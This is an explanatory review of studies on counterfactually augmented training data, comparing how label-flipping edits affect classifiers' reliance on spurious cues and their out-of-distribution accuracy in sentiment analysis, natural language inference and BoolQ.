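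In another test, the team deleted every passage that a worker had changed from the original training reviews. The remaining text fitted either label, so a classifier that didn't use spurious cues should have learned nothing from it. Yet the SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM labelled between 57.8% and 60.2% of complete test reviews correctly. ELMo and BERT stayed near 50%, which fits BERT's smaller drop in accuracy on edited reviews but not ELMo's larger one.

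### Why "horror" loses its weight

The SVM shows most directly what the edits changed, because it stores one weight for each word:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ measures how often word i occurs in the review, wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". After training on the original reviews alone, the SVM gave large positive weights to "romantic", "my" and "has", and large negative weights to "horror", "script" and "minutes". Horror films tend to get less favorable reviews on IMDb, but the genre does not make a review negative.

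Like "gay" in the earlier example of edited comments, "horror" stays in place when workers reverse a review. The difference between the two scores is:

score(edited) − score(original) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ′ is the value in the edited copy. Every word that the worker left alone has the same value in both texts and drops out of the sum. The weight of "horror" therefore cannot help the SVM tell the two reviews apart. It shifts both scores by the same amount, which helps with one review and hurts with the other. Training normally penalises large weights, so a weight that brings no benefit shrinks towards zero. When Kaushik and colleagues trained on the combined data, "horror" and "romantic" did in fact stop predicting sentiment. Training on the edits alone would not achieve this, because "horror" then becomes a sign of praise. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy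 of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later described this separation of genre from sentiment with a simple causal model.

The cancellation is exact only for words that workers never added or removed. Kaushik and colleagues write that workers never edited the irrelevant words on their list, but the list includes "even", which, by their own count, was among the words that workers most often added and removed. It also includes "minutes", which one of their sample edits adds to a negative review.

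### Did the models learn sentiment or the workers' style?

A model could become more accurate on edited reviews while still relying on genre. If it can tell which reviews were edited, it might learn to treat "horror" as a bad sign in original reviews and a good sign in edited ones. It would then do well on both test sets.

Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell edited texts from originals. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, BERT scored 77.3% and naive Bayes 69.2%. On SNLI, where two-thirds of the texts in each comparison were edited, always answering "edited" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% on pairs with edited premises and 69.7% on pairs with edited hypotheses, so the short SNLI edits were hard to detect.

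Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, repeated the film-review test with a different network built on BERT and got 79.6%. The network scored 84.0% on negative reviews and 75.2% on positive ones. The signs of editing were often awkward phrases created by swapping a single word, as when "One of the great classic comedies" became "One of the bad classic comedies", which few people would write unprompted. Reviews that researchers had edited for contrast sets were almost as easy to recognise, so careless crowd workers were not the only cause.

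Schmaltz also tested whether a model needs to see an edit next to its original. He removed the originals of the edited reviews from the training data and put unrelated original reviews in their place:

| Training data in Schmaltz's test | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Originals with their own edits (3,400) | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Edits with unrelated originals (3,400) | 89.5 | 95.7 |

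On edited reviews, the matched pairs improved accuracy by 7.8 points over originals alone, and the unmatched mixture by 7.0. Schmaltz concludes that much of the gain came from the particular language of the edited reviews. The result does not rule out cancellation, because "horror" would still appear mostly in negative reviews among the unrelated originals and mostly in positive ones among the edits, so its overall counts would roughly balance without any pairs. Matching mattered more when edits were a small part of the data. With about 19,000 originals, the matched edits improved accuracy on edited reviews by 6.4 points and the unmatched ones by only 2.3.

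### Results on other websites

Text from other sources is a better test of the two explanations because nobody has edited it. If a model had merely learned separate rules for edited and original reviews, its rule for edits would not help on this text. Kaushik and colleagues therefore tested their film-review classifiers on Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, magazines and software, on Twitter messages, and on Yelp reviews. Few of these texts concern film genres, but "excellent" and "awful" mean the same in all of them.

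The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 texts, half of them edited, with baselines trained on 3,400 original texts. Each cell lists two out-of-distribution accuracies, first for the classifier trained with edits and then for the baseline.

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
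| ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, where the baseline scored 0.7 points higher. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM improved most. Neither had other text to learn from, but the SVM didn't either, and it gained less.

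Some of these differences were too large because the test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a model could gain or lose accuracy just by leaning towards one label. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on balanced sets with four types of classifier, leaving out ELMo. The edits helped in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the gain was less reliable than its direction. Naive Bayes now gained 4.3 points on Amazon reviews instead of 15.7, while BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on Twitter and 2.3 on Yelp.

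Adding the edits sometimes lowered accuracy on Twitter, where Schmaltz tested his own network on 4,750 messages, half positive and half negative. With 3,400 training reviews, accuracy was 77.8% when all were originals and 64.2% when the set combined originals with their own edits. For a version built on a smaller BERT model that ignores capital letters, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. With 19,000 originals, adding the edits lowered accuracy for the first version and raised it for the second. Schmaltz suspects that matched pairs made the network rely on the words that workers had swapped, few of which occur in tweets. His network kept BERT's parameters fixed, whereas Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned them, so the benefit may depend on how a model is trained as well as on the data.

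### Results for natural language inference

BERT handled edited texts much worse on SNLI than on film reviews. The table gives its accuracy after training on different data.

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Originals and edits (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

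Training BERT on a mixture of original and edited pairs, rather than on the same number of original pairs, raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 points on edited hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on original SNLI. Training on 500,000 original pairs gave accuracy ten points lower than the much smaller mixture on edited premises, but higher on edited hypotheses.

A model that ignores the premise cannot score above 50% on the edited premises, because each hypothesis appears twice in that test set, with the two labels it did not have originally, and the model gives the same answer both times. If it predicts the original label, it gets both items wrong, and if it predicts another label, it gets one right. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on only the hypotheses of the full SNLI training set, and it predicted the original label 69.0% of the time. On edited premises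 it should therefore score about half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%, and it scored 15.4%.

The same design makes the hypothesis less useful in training. When originals and edits are combined, the original hypothesis appears with all three labels, each time with a different premise. A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from this combined data scored 44.0% on original SNLI, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary hypotheses. Trained on the edits alone, it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% from always predicting the most common label.

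The edits therefore left a model with much less to gain from ignoring the premise. But the large improvement was on a test set that the same pool of workers produced under the same instructions as the training edits, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test their NLI models on an outside dataset such as MNLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported such tests, in which the edits had no advantage over a similar amount of unedited data.

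## Did label-flipping edits beat ordinary data of the same size or cost?

Label-flipping edits did not beat the same number of ordinary examples in natural language inference, and they made models worse at handling sentences with an added negation. The two kinds of data performed about equally well in question answering, and edits had a small advantage in sentiment analysis. Whether edits are good value depends on their price, and published estimates of that price differ.

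The gains from edits can look large when the baseline has less training data. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), BERT scored 54.3% on MNLI after training on the original SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had selected, and 63.5% after training on those pairs plus their edits. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, rose from 67.9% to 71.0%. But the edits made the training set five times as large, so this comparison doesn't show whether buying the same number of ordinary pairs would have helped as much.

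### Edited and ordinary SNLI at the same size

Huang, Liu and Bowman compared edits with ordinary pairs in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew five samples of ordinary pairs, in case one was unusually good, and repeated each training run 20 times with varied settings.

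On MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs, the median model trained with edits did no better than the median model trained on ordinary pairs. It beat the model trained on the originals alone, so the edits were useful as extra data. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar comparison on more models, again with equal numbers of training examples. The table gives their accuracies for BERT, RoBERTa and SBERT, a smaller model designed for comparing sentences. The "matched" part of MNLI has the same genres as MNLI's own training data and the "mismatched" part has different ones, but both are new to a model trained on SNLI.

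| Model and training pairs | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Negation | Word Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 57.4 | 59.4 | 41.0 | 50.8 |
| BERT, with edits | 58.5 | 60.8 | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 70.4 | 71.3 | 52.5 | 61.8 |
| RoBERTa, with edits | 70.4 | 70.8 | 45.8 | 64.8 |
| SBERT, ordinary | 53.9 | 55.9 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| SBERT, with edits | 55.9 | 58.7 | 35.1 | 54.9 |

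The differences on MNLI are small, about as large as the variation in accuracy between the seven runs of a single model. The last two columns come from a collection of challenge sets that Huang and colleagues also used. Word Overlap tests whether a model relies on how many words the two sentences share, and edits helped there. Negation adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label, but a model that associates "not" with contradiction will often get the pair wrong.

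Edits lowered all three models' scores on Negation by 5.5 to 10 points. Huang and colleagues had already found the same harm, and their model trained with edits did worse than even the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. They suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, one of the best-known spurious cues. They are probably right, since "no" was among the words workers inserted most often to create a contradiction.

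Edited and ordinary data gave similar results on most of the other challenge sets, including one that tests four kinds of reasoning. Another set, of adversarial examples, was too hard to show differences between the models, which all scored below 3%.

Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set to measure how much new language it contained. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200, the pairs with edits 42,500 and the originals alone 21,500. An edit repeats most of its original, so it adds less new text than an ordinary example. For edits to beat ordinary data, what the model learns from the changed words must more than make up for this repetition. On MNLI, the two kinds of data gave roughly equal results.

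### What the same money buys

Suppose an edit costs r times as much as a new example and improves a model v times as much. Edits are then the better purchase when v is greater than r. The MNLI results suggest that v is close to 1, so edits are worth buying only if they cost less than new examples. On the Negation set, v was below zero because edits made the model worse, so they would not have been worth using even if they were free.

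Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, argue that edits are much cheaper than ordinary data. They gave crowd workers a BoolQ passage, a yes-or-no question about it and the answer, and asked them to flip the answer by adding or removing at most four words in the question. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) could become "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). They encouraged workers to keep editing until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ assigned a low probability to the correct answer.

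Three people then answered each new question, and the team dropped questions that could not be answered from the passage or that had no majority answer. Annotators checked the remaining questions again, one at a time and without seeing the other versions. The result was 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing an original question and its edits. Some edits did not change the answer, so the data are a slightly looser version of CAD.

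These questions cost $0.20 each. Khashabi and colleagues did not know what a BoolQ question had cost, but assumed that writing a new one would typically cost $0.60, which makes r one third. An edit also needs an original to start from, so the whole budget cannot go on edits. If b is the number of new questions the budget could buy, and every cluster has one original and three edits, the total is:

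number of questions = 4b / (1 + 3r)

Khashabi and colleagues set b at 1,500, which comes to $900 at the assumed price. The table works out what this sum buys.

| Purchase | Price of an edit | New questions | Edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions only | – | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Clusters, r = 1/3 | $0.20 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Clusters, r = 0.6 | $0.36 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
| Clusters, r = 1 | $0.60 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |

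Khashabi and colleagues estimate that if an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a RoBERTa model trained on clusters of questions and their edits would do about 10% better on BoolQ questions edited by experts. It would do about 5% better on questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset from a different source. They conclude that edits are worth buying up to a cost ratio of about 0.6, though the gains they state for that ratio range from 3% to 9%.

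The advantage came mainly from having more questions. When the total was fixed at 3,700 and the cluster size varied from one to four, accuracy stayed about the same on two of the three test sets. An edited question then helped about as much as a new one, as in the SNLI experiment.

Their results for the complete datasets are more mixed. The edited training set (9,727 questions) is nearly the same size as the ordinary BoolQ training set (9,427). The model trained on the edited set scored 76.5% on MultiRC, compared with 70.3% for the model trained on the ordinary set, but it scored 1.8 points lower on the expert edits and 7.5 points lower on ordinary BoolQ. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so the gain is about 16 questions, and Joshi and He later found that more BoolQ edits lowered the score on MultiRC.

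### Are edits really cheaper?

The case for edits in question answering depends on the assumed $0.60. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether editing saves time when people write NLI data. In the baseline, professional annotators followed the SNLI procedure, writing three hypotheses for each premise in empty boxes. In one variant, each box started with a copy of the premise to edit, and in another, it started with a similar sentence from Wikipedia.

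All of these methods took three to four minutes per premise. Pre-filled text therefore saved no noticeable time, presumably because annotators spend more time thinking than typing. If price is proportional to time, r is about 1, and $900 buys 1,500 examples with or without pre-filled text.

This is only indirect evidence about label-flipping edits, because the annotators did not start from a labeled example. For a more direct estimate, crowd workers in the pilot study took about four minutes to edit one SNLI sentence, while Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote a new hypothesis every 60 to 80 seconds. An edit therefore took three to four times as long as a new example. Trained professionals probably work faster than crowd workers, so the true ratio may be lower, but neither estimate for NLI is close to one third.

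Edits may have been cheap in BoolQ because a worker reads a passage once and then writes several edits. If so, a developer could get some of the same saving by asking for several new questions about each passage. Edits compare less well for film reviews, because websites already hold huge numbers of reviews with star ratings. Another labelled review therefore costs almost nothing, while Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit before any checking. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes workers have to write the questions, which is not true when a developer has a supply of real ones.

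Bowman and colleagues also found that editing removed spurious cues without making the data more useful. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 57.9% on the baseline data and 40.4% on the data made by editing the premise. "Never" occurred in 255 baseline hypotheses, 231 of them contradictions, but this link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared in the edited-premise data. They then trained RoBERTa on each dataset of 8,500 examples and further trained it on each of eight other language tasks. The average score on those tasks was 72.2 after the baseline data, 69.6 and 70.3 after the two kinds of edited data, and 67.3 with no NLI training.

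### Why did sentiment analysis look better?

Kaushik and colleagues' sentiment classifiers usually did better on text from other websites when half of their training reviews were label-flipping edits. Their baseline also used a training set of the same size, so a missing size control cannot explain why these results differ from the NLI results. The quality of the baseline may explain part of the difference. The table compares Kaushik and colleagues' BERT results with those of Qiu and colleagues.

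| BERT, accuracy on | Ordinary reviews, Kaushik | Ordinary reviews, Qiu | With edits, Kaushik | With edits, Qiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 89.9 |

The two teams' models scored within 1.3 points of each other when trained with edits. Without edits, Qiu and colleagues' model did much better than the other team's, so the advantage of edits shrank on Twitter, vanished on Amazon and reversed on Yelp. The test samples may have differed, but that should have affected models trained with and without edits. It seems more likely that Qiu and colleagues trained more effectively on ordinary reviews, perhaps by choosing better settings. Edits still raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points for BERT, 0.5 for RoBERTa and 1.1 for SBERT across these three sources and a fourth, made up of short extracts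 from film reviews.

The number of labels does not explain the rest. BoolQ has two labels, like sentiment analysis, but its edits were no better than the same number of new questions. NLI's third label, neutral, may still add difficulty, since two sentences can be unrelated in many ways. Qiu and colleagues found that BERT's average accuracy on outside NLI data rose from 53.9% to 55.6% when they left neutral examples out of one part of their training method.

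Stronger models seem to benefit less. Joshi and He found that edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 0.5 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 3.8. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on outside data, BERT gained an average of 0.3 points in NLI and RoBERTa lost 0.8, while in sentiment analysis they gained 0.9 and 0.5. The task matters too, since both models benefited more in sentiment analysis, probably because reviewers praise and complain in similar words whatever they are reviewing, whereas an inference can depend on almost any word in either sentence.

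### Training on pairs instead of single texts

Defenders of edits reply that these experiments wasted the most useful information in the data. Ordinary training shuffles the examples and so discards the record of which edit belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use it through an additional penalty:

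penalty = 1 − (g · d) / (|g| |d|)

Each text is represented as a list of numbers, and d is the edited text's list minus the original's. The gradient g is the direction in which changing the original's numbers would alter the model's output fastest. The penalty is 0 when g and d point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, so it trains the model to respond most strongly to the kind of change the editor made.

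The table gives accuracy on outside data for Teney and colleagues' simple models. As a control, they also applied the penalty to randomly matched texts.

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With penalty, true pairs | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| With penalty, random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

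Correct pairing mattered in sentiment analysis, where random pairs lowered the model's accuracy on Amazon and Yelp to near chance. The NLI result is weaker evidence that correct pairing matters. Training on the edits without the penalty lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding the penalty raised it by 4.4, but applying the penalty to random pairs still raised it by 3.3. The final score was also only 0.8 points above training on the originals alone, and the model was not very accurate in either case.

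PairCFR, Qiu and colleagues' method, keeps each original and its edits in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment. It also combines two losses:

total loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × classification loss

The contrastive loss is low when texts with the same label have similar internal representations and texts with different labels have dissimilar ones. λ sets the balance between this loss and the classification loss. Qiu and colleagues argue that the classification loss alone encourages a model to rely on the edited words, since those are enough to separate an edit from its original. The contrastive loss also requires the model to separate each text from unrelated texts in the batch, which differ in many other words, and this encourages the model to use those words too.

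The next table shows average accuracy on outside data, including the challenge sets for NLI. For a fair comparison, the "contrastive" column gives the better of two methods that applied a contrastive loss to ordinary data, without label-flipping edits.

| Task and model | Ordinary | Ordinary, contrastive | Plain edits | Edits, gradient penalty | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
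| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.1 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| NLI, BERT | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 |

PairCFR beat ordinary training in every row, by 2.1 to 3.2 points, so the way a model trains on edits matters. For RoBERTa, however, much of the gain did not require edits. PairCFR beat ordinary data with a contrastive loss by only 0.4 points in sentiment analysis and 0.9 in NLI. For BERT, the advantage was larger, at 1.2 points in sentiment analysis and 3.2 in NLI.

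PairCFR only partly repaired the damage on the Negation set. RoBERTa scored 55.2% with it, above the 52.5% from ordinary training, but BERT and SBERT remained below their ordinary baselines. Putting pairs in the same batch, without the contrastive loss, raised RoBERTa's score on this set from 45.8% to 54.4%. The same change lowered the MNLI accuracy of T5, another pretrained language model, so pairing alone is not reliable. ECF, the pair-aware method from *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, is not reliable either. It raised RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy from 71.0% to 72.7% in the original experiments, but when Qiu and colleagues applied it to SBERT, average accuracy on outside NLI data fell from 51.6% to 47.6%.

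Edits did best on cost with T5. Trained with PairCFR on 8,300 original and edited pairs, the model averaged 64.5% on the outside NLI tests, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. The edited set would be cheaper as long as an edit cost less than about 2.75 times as much as a new pair. Nearly all the advantage came from Word Overlap, where the model scored 67.1% with the edited set and 52.9% with the ordinary pairs. The edited set was ahead by 1.5 and 0.2 points on the two parts of MNLI and five points behind on SNLI itself.

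## Why do label-flipping edits help in some settings and hurt in others?

Label-flipping edits weaken every association the editors leave alone, spurious or not. They should therefore help when editors change most of the features that determine the label, and when the spurious cues fail in the new data. They can hurt when editors keep making the same few kinds of change, because the model then learns to ignore other useful features. The words editors insert can also become cues. Two simple mathematical models explain these effects, and experiments on reviews, SNLI and BoolQ partly confirm them.

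### How a useless feature acquires weight

Why would a model rely on film genre at all, when words of praise predict the sentiment better? In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues answer with a model of a text that has just two features. In a film review, x₁ could be the amount of praise and x₂ the genre. A hidden factor z, such as production quality, influences both features, but only x₁ affects the label y:

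x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are constants, and each u is independent random variation with a normal distribution. The label is a number, and linear regression predicts it by giving each feature a weight. If both features are measured exactly, x₁ gets the weight a and x₂ gets zero, because the genre adds no information about the label beyond what the praise provides.

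This changes if the regression sees only a noisy version of x₁. Suppose that a, b and c are all 1, that z and each u have variance 1, and that the noise has variance s. The general formulas then reduce to:

weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight of x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 both are one third. Genre gains weight because it carries information about z, and z helps estimate the praise that the noise hides. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents meaning imperfectly, which has an effect similar to random noise. For example, a classifier that misses irony has only a noisy measure of praise.

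Noise on the genre has the opposite effect. If s stays at 1 and x₂ gets noise of variance 5, the weight of x₁ rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the weight of x₂ falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

Label-flipping edits reduce the weight of x₂ to zero, even if the model measures praise badly, because they change the label but not x₂. Kaushik and colleagues get the same result when they reverse the causal direction, so that the reviewer's opinion produces the words.

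### Replacing words with random ones

The model leads to a testable prediction. If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious cues and do worse on other websites. Replacing the remaining words instead should hurt performance on those websites less, or even improve it.

Kaushik and colleagues replaced either all the edited words or all the other words in IMDb reviews with random words, then trained classifiers on the altered reviews. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier gained or lost.

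| Classifier and words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM, other words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

As predicted, replacing the edited words or the unedited words lowered the SVM's accuracy by about the same amount on IMDb, but on Yelp only replacing the edited words lowered it. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp either way, but less than half as much when the unedited words were replaced, even though reviews contain many more of them. The pattern did not appear when automatic methods chose the important words by measuring which ones most influenced a classifier.

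The NLI version of the experiment is weaker evidence because it used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label rather than words they had edited. Kaushik and colleagues kept only entailments and contradictions with at least ten highlighted words, so guessing between the two labels would score 50%.

| Words replaced in BERT's training data | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
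|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| All highlighted words | 71.9 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| All other words | 85.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

Without the highlighted words, BERT learned almost nothing that worked on MNLI, so those words matter. But replacing the other words lowered accuracy on MNLI rather than raising it. The drop was about five points, nearly as large as on SNLI. Many of the selected pairs also had more highlighted words than others, so the two replacements removed different amounts of text.

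Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and point out that a spurious cue can still work on new data. What a model learns about genre from book reviews may be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but still work for audiobooks. Their analysis also assumes that only one feature affects the label and that the editor always changes it. Real sentences have many such features, and an editor who makes a minimal change will leave most of them unchanged.

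### Useful features that nobody edits

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with an SNLI-style premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which a worker can turn into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then occurs once with each label, so a classifier that counts words learns to use only the verb. It can't learn from this pair that "The three children near the lady are eating something" is also a contradiction. The number matters as much as the verb, but the edit removes its correlation with the label, as it would for a spurious cue.

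To work out when this does more harm than good, Joshi and He use a linear model with many features. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature varies around a mean that changes sign with the label, and the further the mean is from zero, the better the feature predicts the label. The sum of the squared means (the squared norm) measures how well a group of features predicts the label. In the case they work through, every feature has variance 1 and the robust and spurious groups each have a squared norm of 1, so the spurious features predict the training labels as well as the robust ones.

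Let R be the sum of the robust features, each multiplied by its mean, and let S be the same sum for the spurious features. Regression then produces these predictions:

- without edits: (R + S) / 3
- with edits to every robust feature: R / 2
- with edits to only some robust features: R₁ / (1 + a)

R₁ is the part of the robust component R that comes from the edited features, and a is the squared norm of those features, which ranges from 0 to 1. Complete edits, which change every robust feature, remove the spurious component S and leave a model that uses only robust features, as in Kaushik and colleagues' analysis. Partial edits also remove S, but they stop the model from using every robust feature that the editors did not change.

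Joshi and He test these models on data in which the spurious features have no relation to the label. They define the error as the average squared difference between a model's prediction and R / 2, the prediction of the ideal robust model. Without edits, the difference is R/6 − S/3. The average of R² is 2 and that of S² is 1, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6. With partial edits it is:

error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

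The table also gives the share of wrong labels, which follows from the same assumptions if the model outputs the label 1 when its prediction is positive and −1 when it is negative.

| Edits | Error | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 24% |
| Partial, a = 0.25 | 0.30 | 31% |
| Partial, a = 0.5 | 0.17 | 24% |
| Partial, a = 0.8 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Complete, a = 1 | 0 | 16% |

On either measure, partial edits are worse than no edits when a is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767 because their appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. The features are correlated because both depend on the label, and including that correlation gives the formula above and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The main conclusion still holds that editing a small part of what determines the label can be worse than editing nothing.

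The threshold also depends on what happens to the cue in the new data. Let k be the strength of the spurious features there, where 1 means that they predict the label as well as in training, 0 means that they are useless, and −1 means that they point the wrong way. Partial edits then produce fewer wrong labels than no edits when:

a > (1 + k)² / 2

If the cue is useless (k = 0), the edits have to cover half of the robust information to help. If the cue half reverses (k = −0.5), covering an eighth is enough. But if k is above about 0.41, even edits that cover all of the robust information make the model mislabel more examples, because they teach it to ignore a cue that still predicts the label.

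This may explain much of the difference between sentiment analysis and NLI. Film genres rarely come up in appliance reviews, so a model that relied on them gains little from them on Amazon. Workers who reversed a whole review had to change many of its opinions, which suggests a fairly large a, whereas an NLI edit often changes a single word or phrase. Feder and colleagues note that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. MNLI is crowdsourced too, so k is probably well above zero for this cue, and edits that removed it would gain little on MNLI. However, nobody has measured a or k for these datasets, and real classifiers are not linear.

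### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' SNLI edits into six perturbation types to see whether real edits have this effect. Replacing short phrases accounted for 40% of the examples and changing negation for only 3%. The other types were replacing single words, inserting words, deleting words, and changing numbers or quantities.

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type and tested it on every type. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The figures are accuracies averaged over five training runs.

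| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

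Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points, but lowered it by 7.4 points on word replacements and by 14 on negation. Training on word replacements lowered accuracy on every other type of edit. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because changing a phrase often changes the kinds of words that the other edits change. Accuracy fell below the baseline in 11 of the 15 tests on a type of edit that the model had not trained on.

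These results depend partly on which examples the researchers drew. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five samples of the data, the average baseline was lower, and accuracy fell below it in only four of the 15 tests. All four involved the model trained on insertions, which scored 71.1% on word replacements (baseline 75.1%) and 57.8% on negation (baseline 66.8%). The harm from insertions therefore seems real, but the harm from word replacements may have been due to chance in the first sample.

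The share of edits in the training data matters too. In another run, Joshi and He used 7,000 training examples, only 10% of them edits, all of one type. The model trained with insertions now scored 80.4% on word replacements, slightly above the baseline's 79.9%, and the two models scored the same on negation. Across all the test edits, adding any one type raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points.

BoolQ gave a similar result. Training on edits alone left the model no better than guessing, so Joshi and He replaced only 683 of the 9,427 ordinary training examples with edits. Accuracy on unseen edit types then rose above the baseline in 10 of 12 tests. For instance, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on edits that changed a negation transferred worst, lowering accuracy on word and phrase replacements by two to three points.

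The linear model suggests why a small share of edits is safer. If a fraction p of the training examples are edits, the association between an unedited feature and the label is 1 − 2p times as strong as before. It vanishes with equal numbers of originals and edits, but with 10% edits it keeps 80% of its strength, so the model can still learn from unedited features. However, spurious cues also keep 80% of their strength, and these tests did not measure how much the models still relied on them.

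### More kinds of edit, more data and stronger models

If missing features are the problem, a wider range of edits should help. Joshi and He first trained on insertions alone, then added one perturbation type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, and with all of them the model beat the one trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. Extra data cannot explain the improvement, because the training set stayed at 1,400 examples throughout. But insertions transferred worst in the other experiment, so part of the gain may have come from having fewer of them rather than from variety.

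Collecting more edits from the same kind of workers eventually stopped helping. Joshi and He found that on MNLI, edited data beat an equal number of ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, the ordinary pairs did better, and performance with edited data levelled off. A new ordinary pair can add a useful feature that is missing from the training set, while another edit often repeats a kind of change that already appears there hundreds of times. Huang and colleagues had compared sets of 8,300 pairs, well above 2,000, which helps to reconcile their negative result with the gains from small sets.

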